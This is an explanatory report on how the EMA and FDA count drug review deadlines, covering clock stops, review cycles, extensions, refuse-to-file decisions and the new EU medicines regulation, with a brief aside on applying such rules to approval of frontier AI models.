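# Clock-stop rules and how drug regulators meet their review deadlines

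## What is a review deadline, and what does it mean to stop the clock?

A review deadline is the time a regulator has to decide whether a company may sell a new product. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, has 210 days to give its opinion on a new drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to act on an ordinary application within ten months. A review can take much longer than either period and still be on time, because neither agency has to count every day. When the EMA's experts send a company questions, they stop counting until the company answers. This pause is called a clock stop. The FDA keeps counting while it waits for answers, but it can extend the deadline, and it starts a new count when a company resubmits a corrected application.

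The nominal deadline is the period stated in a law or in an agency's published goals. The elapsed time, which is how long patients and shareholders wait, counts every calendar day from first submission to final decision, whether the agency or the applicant used it.

### What the regulator reviews

The section of the U.S. Code headed *New drugs* bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce until an FDA approval is in effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) likewise requires EU approval before the medicines listed in its annex can be marketed, and companies may use the same EU-wide procedure for many other new medicines. The company carries the burden of proof, and the EU authorities must refuse a medicine if the applicant has not sufficiently shown its quality, safety or efficacy.

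The application is the company's attempt at that proof. An FDA application includes full reports of the studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness, its components and composition, a description of the manufacturing methods and quality controls, and the proposed label. The FDA can also ask for samples. Reviewers who find a gap, such as a side effect that nobody followed up or a manufacturing step without test data, can rarely fill it themselves, because the company holds the data and runs the factory. Part of a long review is therefore spent waiting for the company, and anyone who sets a deadline has to decide how to count those days.

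### Where the deadlines came from

Banning the sale of drugs before approval protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from them until the review ends. The company loses money too, because it earns nothing from the drug during the review while the drug's patents get closer to expiring.

Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a new drug application. In *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal agencies for Congress, said the FDA had to weigh a new drug's risks and benefits carefully and also make the drug available as soon as possible. According to GAO, Congress considered the 180-day deadline a fair balance between the government's need for time and the industry's interest in prompt marketing.

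The FDA generally missed the limit. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration's Drug Approval Process* (1979) gives an average of 34 months for the 80 applications that the FDA approved in fiscal year 1978. GAO's own average for applications submitted in 1975 was about 20 months. GAO pointed out that the FDA had averaged everything it approved in 1978, including applications that had been pending for years, while GAO had followed a single year's submissions. GAO's average also has to leave out any 1975 application that the FDA had still not approved, so it probably understates how long reviews took. GAO attributed the delays partly to vague FDA guidelines on what an application should contain, frequent changes of reviewer during reviews, and scientific disagreements.

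Upjohn applied in 1982 to sell Ansaid, an arthritis drug, and waited 79 months for approval. It complained that the delay was unwarranted, saying similar drugs had taken an average of 26 months. In *FDA Premarket Approval* (1992), GAO accepted the complaint only in part. While the application was pending, people were having severe reactions to several drugs of the same type, which was an unusual situation for the FDA, and GAO thought Upjohn's claim was strongest for one two-year stretch. The 79-month total combines time when the FDA was working, time when it had reason to hesitate and time when the application may have sat idle.

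By 1992 the average review took over three times the 180-day limit, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group in the United States. BIO is an interested party, but its figure agrees with the GAO numbers in Oncology News International's *FDA Improves Drug Approval Times*, which are 33 months in 1987 and 19 months in 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* recounts that Congress was worried about the backlog and the patients who might benefit from the delayed drugs. In 1992 it passed that act (PDUFA), which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on faster reviews. The FDA had not always wanted such fees. In the agency's own history of them, Woodcock and Junod describe a 1983 FDA study that repeated three decades of doubts about whether they were wise or workable.

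By 1995 the average for drugs in the fee programme had fallen to 13.5 months. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports* credit the fees with a large reduction in review times. The fees probably do not explain all of the improvement, because approvals were already getting faster before the agency had the money.

### A limit in law and a promised goal

The EU's 210 days are a statutory time limit that applies to each application separately. The EMA has to deliver its opinion within that time after receiving a valid application. A new medicines regulation will shorten the limit to 180 days, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) by DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department. The EU published the regulation on 3 December 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*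 (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

The FDA's ten-month deadline is a performance goal that covers a share of applications. As Congress requires, the agency works out its goals with the industry and other interested groups, and it publishes them in a letter. The current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, commits the FDA to act on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. The FDA judges itself on each fiscal year's applications as a group. If it received 100 standard applications in a year, ten could run late, by a week or by two years, and it would still meet its goal.

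US law also still sets a 180-day limit, but the same clause allows any additional period the FDA and the applicant agree on. Companies and investors watch the ten-month goal, which is well beyond 180 days.

The default at expiry is what happens to the product if the deadline passes without a decision. In both systems the drug stays off the market, because the ban on selling unapproved drugs has no exception for late decisions. A late opinion puts the EMA in breach of its legal duty, and a late FDA action lowers the percentage of that year's applications that the agency acted on in time. The agencies still have reasons to care about lateness. For example, Congress must renew the FDA's fee programme every five years.

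Meeting the deadline doesn't always settle whether a drug will be approved, either. The EMA's 210 days end with a scientific opinion, and the European Commission then takes the legal decision. The FDA meets its goal by sending the company a letter at the end of a full review. This can be a complete response letter, which declines to approve the application in its present form and lists what is wrong with it. A complete response letter sent by the deadline counts toward the 90 percent goal just as an approval does.

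### Counting every day

To compare reviews across agencies, it helps to sort the calendar days by who was using them. Agency time means the days on which the regulator's clock is running. Applicant time means the days on which the regulator waits for the company. Two smaller items complete the account, one at the beginning of a review and one at the end, and together they give an identity:

**elapsed time = completeness check + agency time + applicant time + any later decision stage, summed over all review cycles**

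A review cycle is one round of review, from a submission or resubmission to the agency's action on it. If the agency turns the application down and the company later resubmits it, the months in between are applicant time. The simplest convention is to assign those months to the cycle that just ended, counting each calendar day only once.

Regulators first check whether an application is complete enough to review. Europeans call this check validation and Americans call it filing review. The Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the final compromise text of the new European law, gives the EMA 20 days for it. The FDA takes 60. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA's ten-month goal starts only after those 60 days, so a standard review that finishes on time takes about a year from submission. For a new version of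 an older ingredient, the ten months start at receipt and include the check, so the review is due about two months sooner.

The EU has a later decision stage because the EMA assesses drugs and the European Commission decides whether to authorise them. The EMA has 15 days to send its final opinion to the Commission, which has 15 days to draft a decision. Member states normally get 22 days to comment, and the Commission then has 15 more to make its decision. These limits add up to 67 days, in addition to the 210 days. The FDA makes its own decisions, so an American review has no such stage.

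In a hypothetical case, an agency has a limit of 200 days. It spends 20 days checking that a new application is complete. Its reviewers work for 120 days, send questions, wait 90 days for the answers and work for another 80 days. They then reject the drug, and the company needs 180 days to run a missing test and apply again. The second round takes 10 days of checking and 100 days of review, and a ministry then takes 30 days to sign the approval.

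| Days | First cycle | Second cycle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Agency time | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Applicant time | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Later decision stage | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Elapsed time | 490 | 140 | 630 |

The agency met its 200-day limit both times and could truthfully publish an average of 150 days per review, although the company waited 630 days.

### Pausing, restarting and moving the end

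The 90 days of waiting in the first cycle come from pausing the clock. EU law suspends the 210-day limit from when the EMA's committee asks the applicant for more information until the applicant supplies it. EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes an assessment as 210 "active" days with one or two interruptions, usually taking around a year in total. Without the pause, a company could answer slowly and force reviewers to either give their opinion late or base it on incomplete evidence. The rule also means that asking a question uses none of the agency's 210 days, however long the answer takes.

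When the FDA sends a complete response letter, the review cycle ends. If the company resubmits, a new cycle begins, with a goal of two months for small corrections or six months for anything larger. Neither cycle counts the time the company spends fixing the application. A drug can therefore take years to go through several cycles, even if the FDA finishes each one on time.

A regulator can also extend the deadline itself. Suppose the company in the example had sent a large new study during the second round, and the agency had added 90 days to its limit in response. The reviewers would have been working during those days, so the days would count as agency time. The review would still have been on time at day 290 because the deadline was later. The FDA can extend its deadline once per cycle, normally by three months, when a company makes a major amendment, meaning a substantial addition to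 an application already under review.

Each of the three devices affects the figures differently. A pause takes days out of agency time but not elapsed time, so comparing the two reveals it. A restart splits one long wait into several short reviews, so finding it requires following the drug from cycle to cycle. An extension changes the deadline but leaves the days in agency time, so it can be found by comparing the final date with the one first announced.

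### Why anyone asks this about AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. If a law made AI developers submit a safety case and wait for approval before releasing a frontier model, its drafters would have to decide how long the reviewers get, whether the clock stops while the developer answers questions, and what happens to the model if the reviewers run out of time.

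## How does the European Medicines Agency's 210-day review work?

The EMA's 210 days fall into blocks of 120, 60 and 30 days. The first two blocks normally end with a list of questions for the company, and the clock stops while the company answers. The last ends with an opinion on whether the European Commission should authorise the medicine.

The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, to which every EU country nominates an expert, issues the opinion. Two of its members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, lead each review with their own teams of assessors. A safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, examines the company's plan for managing the medicine's risks once it is on sale. EMA staff support both committees, and part of their job is to keep each review within the legal time limit.

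### The law behind the count

Article 6(3) of the 2004 Regulation of the European Parliament and Council sets the 210-day limit, and Article 7(c) provides for a pause for the committee's questions. The clock also stops while the applicant prepares oral or written explanations.

The Regulation sets no maximum length for a pause. When the committee asks for information, it must set a deadline, which could be a week or a year away. The 210-day limit stays suspended until the company provides the information, even if the company misses that deadline. The only general caps on waiting time are in a guideline that the committee wrote for itself.

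Article 6(3) also requires the analysis of the scientific data to take at least 80 days, unless both rapporteurs declare that they have finished sooner.

### Before day 1

A company should tell the EMA at least seven months ahead that it plans to apply, according to *European Medicines Agency pre-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026). The committee uses the time to appoint the rapporteurs. When the application arrives, EMA staff validate it by checking that the electronic file has the right structure and then that the required documents are there. They don't judge the science at this stage.

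If something is missing, the staff ask for it, and the company has up to two months to supply it. If it doesn't, the EMA closes the application and charges an administrative fee, and the company has to submit a new application.

Once an application is valid, the clock starts on the EMA's next start date. The agency publishes one start date for each month, so a company that misses a date waits for the next. A company with a faulty application could therefore spend two months fixing it and some weeks more waiting for day 1, all of which counts as part of the completeness check.

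### Day 1 to day 120

The rapporteur's and co-rapporteur's teams assess the evidence independently and write separate reports, which reach the rest of the committee around day 80. The EMA also sends the company copies, warning that they contain only the two teams' preliminary conclusions. Other members may still drop some concerns and add new ones, but the company gets about 40 days' notice of what it will probably have to answer while the agency's clock is still running.

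The safety committee's rapporteur reports on the risk management plan by day 94, and members of both committees send comments by day 100. On day 112 the rapporteurs discuss a draft list of questions with EMA staff and peer reviewers. The peer reviewers are other committee members who check the quality of the two assessments, especially where the two differ, and the company never sees their comments.

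The full committee adopts the list of questions on day 120, and the clock stops. The committee also has to request any inspection of a factory or clinical trial site by then.

### How long a company may take to answer

The EMA's *Time allowed for applicants to respond to questions and issues* (2009) sets out the committee's caps on waiting time. The committee first adopted such rules in 2006 and revised them for January 2009. The EMA still refers applicants to them for the length of clock stops.

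A company has three months to answer the first list. It can ask for up to three more by writing to the committee's chair with a scientific justification. The committee considers the request at its next meeting and should agree only if the extra time would let the company answer fully. It would not normally accept a delay beyond six months from the date of the list.

Clock stops mostly give the applicant time to work, but the agency also does some unrecorded work during them. The rapporteurs and EMA staff should be available to explain the questions, and they may comment on how the company plans to answer. This can take two rounds of meetings or calls. The procedure for any inspection also begins at day 120, so inspectors can use the months of the pause to prepare.

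The caps are partly meant to deter what the committee calls premature applications, in which a company applies before its evidence is ready and then adds substantial new data during the review. If pauses had no limit, a company with an unfinished trial could apply, wait for the first list of questions, and complete the trial while the clock was stopped. It might reach the market sooner than if it had waited to apply. But the rapporteurs would have spent 120 days on an application missing its most important results, and would then have 90 days left to assess them.

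To try to prevent this, the guideline caps the pauses and bars companies from using their answers to introduce substantial data from new studies, unless the committee asked for the data. Follow-up results from studies already in the application are acceptable. Rapporteurs can also tell a company before it applies that the application looks premature, but the company can ignore them.

The exception for requested data makes the rule harder to enforce. Another stated aim of the guideline is to give companies enough time to respond, including when the committee has asked for results from additional studies. If the committee asks for a missing result and the company needs eight months to produce it, the committee can wait or judge the medicine without it. Refusing to wait would discourage premature applications, but it might also keep a good medicine from patients. A committee focused on the medicine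 under review will often be tempted to wait, and the words "not normally" allow it to.

### Day 121 to day 210

The day the company submits its answers counts as day 121, whether the company took three weeks or six months to prepare them. On day 157, the committee and the company receive the rapporteurs' joint report on the answers. The safety committee adopts its advice on the risk management plan around day 166, and the rapporteurs circulate a revised report on day 172. Inspectors have until day 180 to deliver their findings.

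On day 180 the committee discusses the report. According to the EMA's step-by-step account, it usually still has questions, which it puts in a list of outstanding issues. The clock then stops again. Under the 2009 guideline, the company has one month to answer in writing, and the committee can add another month in exceptional circumstances. The committee will accept very little new data, because the rapporteurs will have only 30 days left once the clock restarts.

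The company may also have to defend its application in person, at a hearing called an oral explanation. Either the company or the committee can request one, and it usually happens when the committee still has major objections. Under the guideline, it normally takes place a month after the written answers. Since the Regulation suspends the limit while the company prepares for it, a hearing could lengthen the second pause by about a month.

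The committee would not normally allow further stops, except for an inspection or for advice from outside experts. This exception seems slightly inconsistent with the Regulation, which requires inspectors to finish within the 210 days and allows the clock to stop only while the applicant prepares information or explanations.

After the clock restarts, the rapporteurs report on the last answers by day 195 and update their report by day 202. The committee adopts its opinion by day 210. Most opinions are unanimous. When members disagree, the majority view prevails, and the EMA publishes the dissenting opinions with the dissenters' names.

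A company can withdraw its application at any time before the committee adopts an opinion. In 2025 the committee adopted 104 positive opinions and 7 negative ones, and companies withdrew 22 applications, according to the EMA.

A company that receives an unfavourable opinion can ask the committee to re-examine it. The company has 15 days to give notice and 60 days from receiving the opinion to set out its grounds. The committee then appoints a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur and has another 60 days to reach a final opinion. The re-examination can cover only the points that the company raises and the data that the committee had the first time. It can therefore add about four months after the committee has met its 210-day limit.

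### From opinion to decision

The 67 days between the opinion and the Commission's decision begin with translation. In the EMA's timetable, the company supplies the product information in every EU language, plus Icelandic and Norwegian, by day 215. The member states check the texts by day 229, the company corrects them by day 235, and the EMA sends the full set to the Commission on day 237. That is 27 days after the opinion, although the Regulation gives the EMA only 15 days to send the opinion itself. To keep the total at 67 days, the Commission gets less time in the published timetable to draft its decision.

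From day 239 to day 261, the Commission consults a committee of member states on the draft, and it adopts the decision on day 277. The Commission can depart from the EMA's opinion if it explains why in detail. If a member state raises an important new scientific question that the EMA has not addressed, the committee's chair has to suspend the procedure and send the application back to the EMA.

### The arithmetic of the calendar

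With months counted as 30 days, the standard pauses are 90 days after the first list and 30 after the second, so the opinion comes on calendar day 330 (210 + 90 + 30). If the company gets both extensions, the pauses double to 180 and 60 days, and the opinion comes on day 450. Adding the Commission's 67 days brings the totals to 397 and 517 days.

| Clock day | What happens | Calendar day, standard pauses | Calendar day, both extensions |
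|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The EMA starts the review | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | The rapporteurs circulate their first reports | 80 | 80 |
| 112 | Peer reviewers discuss the draft questions | 112 | 112 |
| 120 | The committee adopts the list of questions; the clock stops | 120 | 120 |
| 121 | The company answers; the clock restarts | 211 | 301 |
| 157 | The rapporteurs circulate a joint report on the answers | 247 | 337 |
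| 180 | The committee adopts the list of outstanding issues; the clock stops | 270 | 360 |
| 181 | The company answers; the clock restarts | 301 | 421 |
| 210 | The committee adopts its opinion | 330 | 450 |
| 237 | The EMA sends the translated opinion to the Commission | 357 | 477 |
| 277 | The Commission decides | 397 | 517 |

Both reviews meet the 210-day limit exactly, although one takes about four months longer than the other. In the slower one, the applicant takes longer (240 days) than the agency (210 days). Neither total includes validation, a hearing or a re-examination, so the process can take longer than 517 days.

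The standard case fits the EMA's description of an assessment as lasting around a year, but it is probably too optimistic about recent practice. The EMA tells applicants that the committee extends clock stops only exceptionally, but its *Key achievements in 2025* reports an average clock stop of 159 days that year, longer than the two standard pauses combined.

### Accelerated assessment

The Regulation cuts the limit from 210 days to 150 for medicines of major interest for public health, particularly new kinds of treatment. The EU has no single definition of major interest, so the company argues its case in a document, ideally of five to ten pages. The rapporteurs make a recommendation and the committee decides. Companies should request the faster timetable at least two or three months before they apply, according to the EMA's *Accelerated assessment*. The committee requires the same evidence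 as in an ordinary review, and agreeing to the faster timetable doesn't commit it to a favourable opinion.

The EMA's *Briefing Note and Recommendations on a Request for Accelerated Assessment* (2021) divides the 150 days of an accelerated assessment into blocks of 90, 30 and 30. The committee adopts its list of questions on day 90, and the clock stops for one month by default. On day 120 the committee either gives its opinion or adopts a list of outstanding issues. If it adopts a list, the clock normally keeps running, so the company's response time counts towards the 150 days. Ideally, the committee keeps the last 30 days for details such as the wording of the product information.

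With that one pause, an accelerated review reaches an opinion on calendar day 180, compared with day 330 for a standard review. The fast route therefore saves 150 days. The lower official limit accounts for 60 of them and shorter pauses for the other 90, so most of the saving depends on the company answering faster. A company that needs three months to answer a list of questions gains much less from the fast route and may not be able to stay on it.

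The committee allows more time for pauses in accelerated reviews of advanced therapies, which include gene and cell treatments. It does so partly because the products are complex and partly because a third committee, which specialises in these therapies, takes part. The 150 days of review are split into blocks of 120 and 30, with a pause of up to three months between them, so an opinion can take 240 calendar days.

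The committee may move the review back to the standard timetable if the company needs a longer pause, an inspection turns out to be necessary, or the rapporteurs find major objections that they can't resolve quickly. The review then has 210 days and can still finish on time. The EMA also doesn't count a review as accelerated if it takes more than 150 days, excluding clock stops, so every review it counts as accelerated is on time by definition.

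Only three of the 104 positive opinions in 2025 followed an accelerated assessment. About half of the 104 were for generics and biosimilars, which are unlikely to qualify because they are copies or close copies of existing medicines, but three is a small number even among the rest. That count presumably excludes reviews that began on the accelerated timetable and then moved to the standard one. The accelerated route's official time advantage will also shrink under the new medicines law, which, according to the EMA, cuts the standard limit from 210 days to 180 but keeps the accelerated limit at 150.

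## Why did European clock stops grow, and what is being done about them?

Clock stops in the average EMA review lasted about 205 days in 2022, far longer than the standard 120 days in the committee's guideline. Companies spent more time answering questions than the agency spent assessing applications, according to *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

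The average has since fallen to 159 days in 2025, according to the EMA, 46 days below the 2022 peak. The EMA's summary of a management board meeting gives averages of 182 days for 2024 and 150 days for the first half of 2025. The average must therefore have risen in the second half of 2025, to about 168 days if the two halves had similar numbers of reviews.

### What the average measures

The EMA's annual report calls the 159 days the average clock-stop duration, but its board summary says the 150 days are for "company clock stop extensions". *EMA Slashes Average Clock-Stop Extensions By 18% To Speed Up Drug Reviews* (Sharma, 2025) also calls the figures extensions. If the 159 days were only extensions, the average company would have taken 279 days to answer, including the standard 120 days.

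The figures almost certainly cover all clock-stop time rather than extensions alone. The guideline normally allows extensions of up to three months after the first list of questions and one month after the second, or about 120 days in total. An average extension of 159 days would exceed that maximum, in a year when the EMA said it had returned to applying the guideline strictly. A total clock stop of 159 days makes more sense, because it falls between the 120 days allowed without extensions and the 240 days allowed with both.

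On this reading, the committee had probably been applying its guideline loosely. In 2023, 42 percent of applicants asked for an extended clock stop because their data were insufficient (Al-Faruque, 2024, *EMA concerned about MAA delays, working on solutions*). If all of them had received the full 120 extra days and no one else had received any, the average clock stop would have been about 170 days. The averages for 2022 and 2024 were higher. Unless far more companies had insufficient data in those years, either companies were also getting extra time for other reasons or some clock stops exceeded the caps.

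### Why companies needed more time

The EMA mainly blames companies that apply too early. According to Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications*, the agency wants to stop companies from applying with very interim trial results and expecting to add more data during an extended clock stop. The committee wrote its guideline partly to prevent this, but the caps do little if companies can count on an extension. The first 120 days of review and a six-month clock stop together last about ten months, so a company could apply ten months before its trial ends and still include the final results in its answers.

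Assessors may also have lengthened clock stops by asking too many questions. EMA's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) describes an effort to change the culture so that assessors focus on key questions and leave out the "nice-to-haves". Assessors have little reason to leave out minor questions when the clock stops for the answers anyway. But minor questions alone would rarely take a company six months to answer, so they probably explain less of the growth than missing data does.

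The EMA also complains that companies don't apply when they say they will. The EMA and the national agencies allocate assessors according to the dates companies give in advance. Al-Faruque reports that only 35 percent of applications arrived on time, about the same share as in the previous four years. A late application doesn't stop any clock, but it may leave assessors with too little work in one month and too much in another. The EMA says this has slowed approvals for years and became unsustainable when the COVID-19 pandemic stretched its resources.

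In 2022 EMA set up a focus group with industry to find out why submission dates slipped. Its *H2-25 MAAs pipeline monitoring exercise* (2026) compares the applications it expected in the second half of 2025 with those it received. Companies submitted 57 percent of the expected applications on time, up from 48 percent in the same months of 2023. The 48 percent figure is a fairer baseline than 35 percent, which seems to cover a longer period. About a third of the expected applications didn't arrive in 2025.

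Companies that postponed gave the EMA an average of 51 days' notice of their first delay, and in one case only three days. Punctuality was worst in September, three months after the EMA had collected the dates for its forecast. Some companies said they postponed because they were coordinating with an FDA application or responding to late feedback from the rapporteurs. Others cited internal delays or a lack of resources, which the EMA thinks may come mainly from poor planning.

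Pressing companies to apply on time could lengthen clock stops. A company that learns at the last minute that a key result will be late can either postpone its application or apply on time and ask for a long pause later. Postponing disrupts the assessors' schedule, but is probably better than giving them an application they can't finish assessing.

### The companies' case for longer pauses

Companies objected when the committee was tightening its guideline in 2008. EMA's *Overview of comments received on guidance on time allowed for applicants* (2008) lists two organisations that commented: EFPIA, which represents the European drug industry, and LFB Biotechnologies, a French company. EFPIA argued that extra time leads to better answers, which make the rest of the review more efficient. A company that ran out of time would have to apply again, and both sides would repeat much of their work.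 EFPIA suggested that the committee could sometimes let a company answer a question after approval instead.

The committee replied that some extensions had added nothing and that it wanted to stop granting them routinely, so it had identified the problem well over a decade before the 2022 peak.

The industry also wanted the committee to accept reasons other than scientific ones. Small companies have fewer people to write answers, and large companies may receive questions from several regulators at once. Partners developing a drug together need time to agree on what to say. The committee refused to change the rule but said companies could mention such reasons in their requests. These difficulties are real, but a company can foresee most of them because it knows how many staff it has and where else it is applying. It can delay its application until it has enough people to answer the questions.

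The industry's complaint about delays on the agency's side was stronger. The rapporteurs' first reports sometimes came late, which left companies less time to prepare before the clock stopped. The industry also pointed out that a company might be ready for its hearing in less than the usual month. The EMA replied that it would schedule hearings case by case, in line with agreed timetables and meeting dates. If a company is ready but has to wait for the next meeting, the wait still counts as applicant time.

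Companies usually meet the EMA six or seven months before they apply. The industry also commented that this is too late to discuss whether an application is premature, because the company has nearly finished preparing it by then. It supported an additional meeting 18 to 24 months before submission. The EMA said the point wasn't relevant to the guideline, but it now has a project to start these discussions earlier and include the rapporteurs.

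### Going back to the 2009 guideline

In April 2024 the EMA introduced a standard form for requesting an extension. By October it had said that its main committee and its Committee for Advanced Therapies would no longer grant extensions for problems that were caused by immature applications or that the company could have foreseen before applying.

The EMA runs this work through a project called GIREX, the Group for Internal Rules on Extensions of Clock Stops. The two committees now discuss every extension request, which the EMA says has made their decisions more consistent. It also says the stricter approach reduced the overall time to approval in the first half of 2025.

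Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success* reports that the companies refused extra time didn't withdraw their applications and managed to answer within the agreed time. Some had probably been asking for time they didn't need. But this was an early result, and answers that arrive on time may still be weak, which might lead to more questions or a negative opinion months later.

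The fall in the average clock stop is also encouraging, but GIREX may not have caused all of it. Half of the 46-day fall had already happened by 2024, when the stricter policy was new. A change in the mix of applications could also have contributed, since generics probably need shorter pauses than new drugs.

### What the new regulation changes

The European Parliament approved the new medicines law on 25 November 2026, according to EPTRI. Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 will enter into force on 23 December, but most of it won't apply until December 2028. The Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures* (2026), the compromise text from February, puts the rules on reviewing applications in Articles 5, 6 and 10. DG SANTE said in March that the content was final but that legal references could still change, so the article numbers in the published regulation may differ.

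The EMA says a simpler structure, with two scientific committees for human medicines instead of five, will make the shorter 180-day limit possible. The new law still suspends the limit while a company answers questions, and it still sets no maximum length for the pause.

The compromise text makes the completeness check stricter. Besides confirming that the documents are there, EMA staff will have to check within 20 days for "critical deficiencies that may prevent the evaluation" of the medicine. If they find any, the EMA gives the company a deadline to fix them, which it can extend once. If the company doesn't supply what is missing in time, the application counts as withdrawn. The EMA can also refuse to validate an application, much as the FDA can refuse to file one.

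The EMA has to write guidelines on what counts as a critical deficiency, and the effect of the check will depend heavily on them. A missing trial report would be easy to spot in 20 days. Judging whether a trial had followed patients for long enough would be much harder, because that can depend on the disease and the size of the drug's effect.

The committee also gets a way to end the review of an immature application. If it finds within 90 days of validation that the data aren't good or mature enough to complete the assessment, it can start terminating the review by describing the deficiencies in writing. The EMA then sets a deadline for the company to address them, and the review is suspended in the meantime. If the company misses the deadline, the review ends and the application counts as withdrawn.

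Termination therefore starts with another pause, and the compromise text doesn't limit its length. A company whose trial is still running might welcome a suspension of several months, so the rule will deter premature applications only if the EMA sets short deadlines. The 90-day window is also tight, because the rapporteurs' first reports arrive around day 80 under the current timetable, which would leave the rest of the committee about ten days to decide. The EMA may have to ask for a preliminary judgement sooner.

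For some medicines, the new law also gives companies a legitimate way to submit evidence early. The EMA can offer a phased review, in which a company submits complete sections of its application as they become ready. This is open to promising medicines for unmet needs, certain antimicrobials and medicines for public health emergencies. The EMA can suspend or cancel the review if the data turn out to be immature. The 180 days start only once the EMA has a valid application, so work on the early sections would presumably not count towards the limit.

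### Would 30 fewer days shorten the wait?

A review that uses the full 210 days of agency time, has the average 2025 clock stop and then takes 67 days to get a Commission decision lasts 436 days from day 1. If nothing else changed, a 180-day limit would shorten it to 406 days, a reduction of about 7 percent. The actual saving could be slightly smaller, because some reviews already finish in less than 210 days.

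The Commission's stage may get shorter too. *New regulations for the centralised procedure* (Berntgen, 2024), an EMA presentation on the original proposal, shows a cut from 67 days to 46. The compromise text shortens each of three steps from 15 days to 12, which saves nine days. Reaching 46 days would also require cutting the member states' time to comment from 22 days to ten.

The table shows how much the total depends on the pauses. The totals are based on the agency using its full limit, and they exclude the completeness check.

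| Scenario | Agency time | Applicant time | Commission stage | Days from day 1 to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current limits, 2022 pauses | 210 | 205 | 67 | 482 |
| Current limits, 2025 pauses | 210 | 159 | 67 | 436 |
| Current limits, standard pauses | 210 | 120 | 67 | 397 |
| 180-day limit, 2025 pauses | 180 | 159 | 67 | 406 |
| 180-day limit and 46-day Commission stage, 2025 pauses | 180 | 159 | 46 | 385 |
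| 180-day limit and 46-day Commission stage, 2022 pauses | 180 | 205 | 46 | 431 |

Cutting the average clock stop from 159 days to the standard 120 would save 39 days under the current law, more than the 30 days the new law takes off the assessment limit. If the average instead rose to 189 days, only a week more than in 2024, it would cancel that 30-day saving. If clock stops returned to their 2022 length, a review would take 431 days, almost as long as in 2025, even with the shorter Commission stage.

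The shorter limit could lead to longer pauses. If the EMA saved its 30 days by sending companies the first reports closer to the clock stop, companies would have less time to start preparing their answers. They might then need a clock stop 30 days longer, and patients would wait just as long. Assessors with less time might also ask the company for analyses they would otherwise have done themselves.

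The new powers to reject immature applications could lower the average clock stop, because the applications with the biggest gaps are likely to need the longest pauses. Rejecting them early would also free assessors for other reviews. But some of the fall would come from removing slow reviews from the average. A company that had to finish its trial and apply again might get its drug to patients no sooner, even if its second review was quick.

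## When does the FDA refuse to start a review?

The FDA already has a power like the one the new EU law gives the EMA. During its 60-day completeness check, it can turn an application away with a refuse-to-file decision. The company can fix the application and resubmit it, but the FDA then treats it as new, and the months in between don't count in the agency's on-time figures.

### The 60-day filing review

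When the FDA accepts a company's application for review, it "files" the application. Under the regulation (eCFR, *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*), filing means the FDA has found the application "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review".

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research follows a staff manual, FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2025). Reviewers from each discipline, such as clinical medicine or toxicology, check their own part of the application. They try to open the datasets, work through a checklist, and separate the gaps that the company could fix quickly from those it couldn't. The reviewers compare their findings at a filing meeting, by day 30 for a priority application and day 45 for a standard one. The director of the review division then decides whether to refuse the application, and the company must receive any refusal by day 60.

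The FDA published the checklists when it revised the manual in October 2025. The clinical checklist has 41 items. Some are quick to check, such as whether every document is in English. Others come close to judging the science, such as whether the main trials appear to be adequate and well controlled, and whether enough patients took the drug. For a drug taken long term, the benchmark is 1,500 patients overall, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. The FDA warned in a press release that the checklists aren't necessarily comprehensive, so it could still refuse to review an application that passes every item.

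### Which gaps justify a refusal

The regulation lists nine grounds on which the FDA may refuse. Six of them concern paperwork, such as a missing application form, an incomplete environmental assessment or no statement that the trials followed the rules on informed consent. Two cover drugs that duplicate an approved product. The broadest ground allows the FDA to refuse an application that doesn't "on its face" contain the information the law requires. (In a few other cases the FDA has no choice, for example when the product needs a different kind of licence.)

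The words "on its face" are supposed to keep the filing review from becoming a quick scientific review. Under the manual, staff should refuse an application only for filing issues, which are problems that make it unreviewable or plainly incomplete. Review issues, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, have to wait for the full review. According to the manual, many problems don't fit neatly into either category, and FDA's *Refuse to File* (2017), a draft guidance for companies, says some review issues can justify a refusal.

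The FDA's earlier advice often determines whether it refuses an application. Suppose a company tests whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours, but not whether patients live longer. The FDA would normally decide during the review whether that is good enough. But if it had already told the company that it wasn't, it can refuse to start the review. It may also refuse an application that relies on one trial if it had asked for two and the company can't justify the change.

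FDA staff should tell a company about easily correctable problems early enough for it to fix them before day 60. These include broken links, a missing financial disclosure form, and a small amount of data that the company collected but forgot to send. A few weeks isn't enough time to supply a missing section, long-term safety data or an adequate trial. Many small problems together can also lead to refusal, and the FDA doesn't have to offer the company a chance to correct them. If the FDA is going to refuse the application because of a serious gap, staff wait until the refusal letter to mention the small problems.

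A company can agree with the FDA beforehand to send minor parts of an application up to 30 days late. Otherwise the manual rejects a "piecemeal approach", in which a company submits early and fills the gaps during the review.

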